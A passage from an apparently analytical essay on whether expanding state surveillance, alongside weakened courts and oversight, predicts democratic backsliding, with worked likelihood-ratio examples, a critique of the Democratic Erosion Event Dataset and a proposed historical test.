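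The simplest definition would count a constraint as weakened when the government disobeys a final ruling, removes the reviewers or changes the law to escape review. If the government lost a case and complied, that would show the constraint still worked. Under this definition, the dismissals of January 2025 would count as a warning, but the tax dispute alone would not.

### The case for watching institutions directly

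If weakening constraints provide most of the warning, observers might do better to ignore surveillance and watch courts, legislatures and election bodies directly. Sato and colleagues' evidence on the order in which institutions decline covers dozens of episodes over more than a century, and nothing comparable exists for surveillance. Attacks on institutions are also more public, since a government can't hide the replacement of a constitutional court the way it can hide a spyware purchase.

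Forecasters already have tools that track democratic erosion much faster than yearly scores do. Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* describes a system that compares newspaper headlines with sample headlines about coups, attacks on judicial independence and leaders evading term limits. The system covers more than 170 countries and forecasts the risk of such events over the next 12 months. Its developers trained the detection model on news up to the end of 2014 and tested it on later news, up to October 2025. They found that it detected events better than fixed keyword searches did, and that the system's forecasts distinguished riskier months from safer ones relatively well. International IDEA's *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2026) describes monthly reports on events in each country, which rate how much each event helped or harmed democracy.

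Analysts' checklists reflect the same priorities. The Steady State, a group of former American national security officials, begins its *Indicators Of Authoritarian Drift* with executive control of judicial appointments, the removal of judges and the transfer of independent agencies' functions to the executive. It also warns that such indicators are "not predictive in isolation".

Institutional indicators also have limits. Sato and colleagues inferred the order of decline partly from how high each indicator scored, so the evidence is weaker than the number of episodes suggests. Formal rules can also stay the same while democracy collapses. The supplement to *An Events-Based Approach to Understanding Democratic Erosion* plots the 12 components of Little and Meng's factual index. In Turkey, seven of them, including term limits and the rules for dismissing the leader, did not change between 2000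 and 2020, although democracy broke down in 2014. Observers therefore have to follow what governments do to judges and election officials as well as what the constitution permits.

There is a convincing case for watching institutions first to predict the start of backsliding. Signs of surveillance are more likely to help later, once a government has captured the courts. At that point, signs about courts no longer distinguish it from other governments that have done the same, but only some of these governments will go on to spy on the opposition or screen officials for loyalty.

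### How much two signs are worth together

Weak signs can be informative in combination. In the earlier invented example, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 2.5 raised a democracy's risk of beginning to decline within two years from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to about 12%. A second, independent sign with a ratio of 5, also invented, would raise the risk to about 40%.

Odds after both signs: 1/19 × 2.5 × 5 ≈ 0.66, a risk of about 40%

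The observer can multiply the ratios only if the signs are independent within each group. Among countries that will decline, seeing one sign must not make the other more likely, and the same must hold among countries that will not decline. Signs with a common cause are often not independent. A terrorist attack might lead a government to loosen the rules on wiretaps and to buy face recognition, whether or not it intends to weaken democracy. According to Tech Policy Press's summary of the study by Sania and colleagues, a security crisis influenced the introduction of four of the six AI systems.

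In a hypothetical group of 1,000 democracies, 50 will decline. The first sign appears in 40 of those 50 and in 304 of the other 950, so it is 2.5 times as common among the democracies that will decline. The second sign appears in 30 of the 50 and in 114 of the 950, so it is 5 times as common.

| Relationship between the signs | Declining countries with both | Other countries with both | Risk when both appear |
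|---|---|---|---|
| Independent within each group | 24 | 36 | 40% |
| Second sign appears only where the first does | 30 | 114 | 21% |

In the bottom row, the risk is the same as if the observer had seen only the second sign, because every country with the second sign also has the first.

If a leader's plan to dismantle democracy causes both signs, and they otherwise occur independently, an observer can still multiply their likelihood ratios. Multiplying becomes misleading when the signs share a cause that is also present in countries that will not decline, such as riots, terrorist attacks or falling prices. Purchases during unrest and face recognition at protests are a risky pair because neither can occur in a quiet year. A loss of oversight and the monitoring of officials are probably closer to independent, though both could follow a major leak of secrets.

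Several signs can also come from a single source. If one leaked file reveals a spyware purchase and lists the journalists targeted with it, both signs depend on the file being genuine.

### What existing event data record about surveillance

The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset (DEED) is the most promising existing source for measuring these ratios. The Democratic Erosion Consortium, a network of scholars at more than 70 universities, builds it from students' case studies and Freedom House's annual country reports. The current version has 22,507 observations from 152 countries between 2000 and 2023. Each can include a month, a description, the person or body responsible, and the target, which would let researchers distinguish spying on journalists from monitoring the general public.

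The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset and Autocratic Consolidation Event Dataset Codebook* (2025) includes a category called "Increased Surveillance", which covers governments that watch people's movements, social media or private messages. The codebook classes every event in this category in advance as a "precursor", meaning an event that leads to erosion. It calls events in which erosion becomes institutionalised "symptoms".

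The "precursor" label cannot be evidence that surveillance comes first, because the coders apply it regardless of when the surveillance happens. They class a verbal attack on judges as a precursor and packing a court as a symptom, but they make no such distinction for surveillance. A law that abolishes warrants would count as a precursor even if the courts had already lost their independence. One of the codebook's examples is Hungary's use of spyware in 2019, nine years after the country's decline began. Another is the monitoring of private messages in China, which was not a democracy to begin with.

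The Hungarian example also has a dating error that matters for early warning. The codebook dates the discovery of Hungary's spyware use to 2019, but that was when the phones were hacked, and the public learned of it in 2021. A researcher who relied on the entry would credit outsiders with two years of warning that they never had. DEED partly addresses this problem for events taken from Freedom House by recording the year the report came out, so researchers can limit a test to what a reader could have known at the time.

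DEED should be much better at recording exposed abuse than growing capacity, because Freedom House is likely to mention a spyware scandal but not a routine software contract. The Consortium's *DEED v7 Dataset Release* (2025) also reports a spike in events in 2020, probably caused by measures against covid. Some of the surveillance recorded that year may have been contact tracing that ended with the pandemic.

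Researchers also need stable countries in the dataset to count false alarms. The Consortium's *Learn About The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset Methodology* says a country qualifies only after a sufficient fall in V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which would exclude stable countries. According to the current codebook, the Consortium has dropped a similar restriction, but researchers would need to confirm that stable democracies now have the same coverage as declining ones.

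Using an early version of its dataset, with 1,763 events from 98 countries, the Democratic Erosion Consortium compared each country's precursors before 2012 with its symptoms afterwards. The number of precursors explained less than 5% of the variation in the number of symptoms. This check was crude because it pooled every kind of precursor and the early years had few events, but it does not support the assumption that events labelled precursors predict later symptoms.

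### A historical test

Researchers could use DEED to test the capacity-and-constraint rule on democracies that were not yet declining. They should make the following choices before looking at any results.

| Part of the test | Choice |
|---|---|
| Countries | Every country that V-Dem classed as a democracy the year before and that was not already in an episode of decline |
| Years | Signs from 2000 to 2012 to build the model, and from 2014 to 2020 to test it |
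| Sign | A published report of increased surveillance within two years of a published report that the government weakened the courts, legislative oversight or an independent watchdog |
| Outcome | An episode of autocratization, by V-Dem's rules, begins in the next two calendar years |
| Comparison group | Democracies in the same year and region, with similar scores and trends, that weakened the same kind of constraint without expanding surveillance |
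| Failure | Decline is no more common than in the comparison group, or surveillance data do not improve forecasts for the test years |

The gap in 2013 separates the periods because the outcomes of signs seen in 2012 are not known until the end of 2014. Stopping at 2020 gives slow declines time to reach V-Dem's threshold, since one that began in 2022 would have until 2025 to do so.

The most important choice is the comparison group. Researchers should compare governments that weakened the courts and expanded surveillance with governments that weakened the courts without expanding surveillance, which isolates what surveillance adds. If they used all other democracies as the comparison, the rule would probably look successful even if surveillance contributed nothing. To judge forecasts, researchers should first build a model from democracy scores, recent trends, unrest and the state of the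 courts, legislature and election body. The rule fails if adding surveillance does not raise that model's AUC-PR, a measure that reflects how many alarms prove right.

The test could detect only a fairly large effect. Suppose constraints weakened in 60 cases, 12 of which came before a decline. If surveillance had also grown in 8 of those 12 and in 16 of the other 48, the likelihood ratio would be 2, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 3.5. A slightly weaker result would be compatible with no effect. It would not prove surveillance irrelevant, but it would be too weak a basis for using the rule to issue warnings.

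Coders should date the surveillance events without seeing the democracy scores. A second set of events would help check their work. *From Text to Events* (2026) uses a language model to extract events from Freedom House reports published between 1990 and 2024. Software would apply the same rules to every country, but hindsight could still affect the results, because a recent model's training data includes what happened to Hungary and Turkey. Researchers could hide the names of countries and leaders, although a capable model might still recognise well-known cases.

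A second test should examine entrenchment, for which surveillance may be the better sign. In democracies already in decline, it would compare governments that expanded surveillance with governments that did not but whose elections were equally fair at the time. It would measure whether the governing party left office after losing either of the next two national elections. If the governments that expanded surveillance left office just as often, surveillance would have failed as a sign of entrenchment too.
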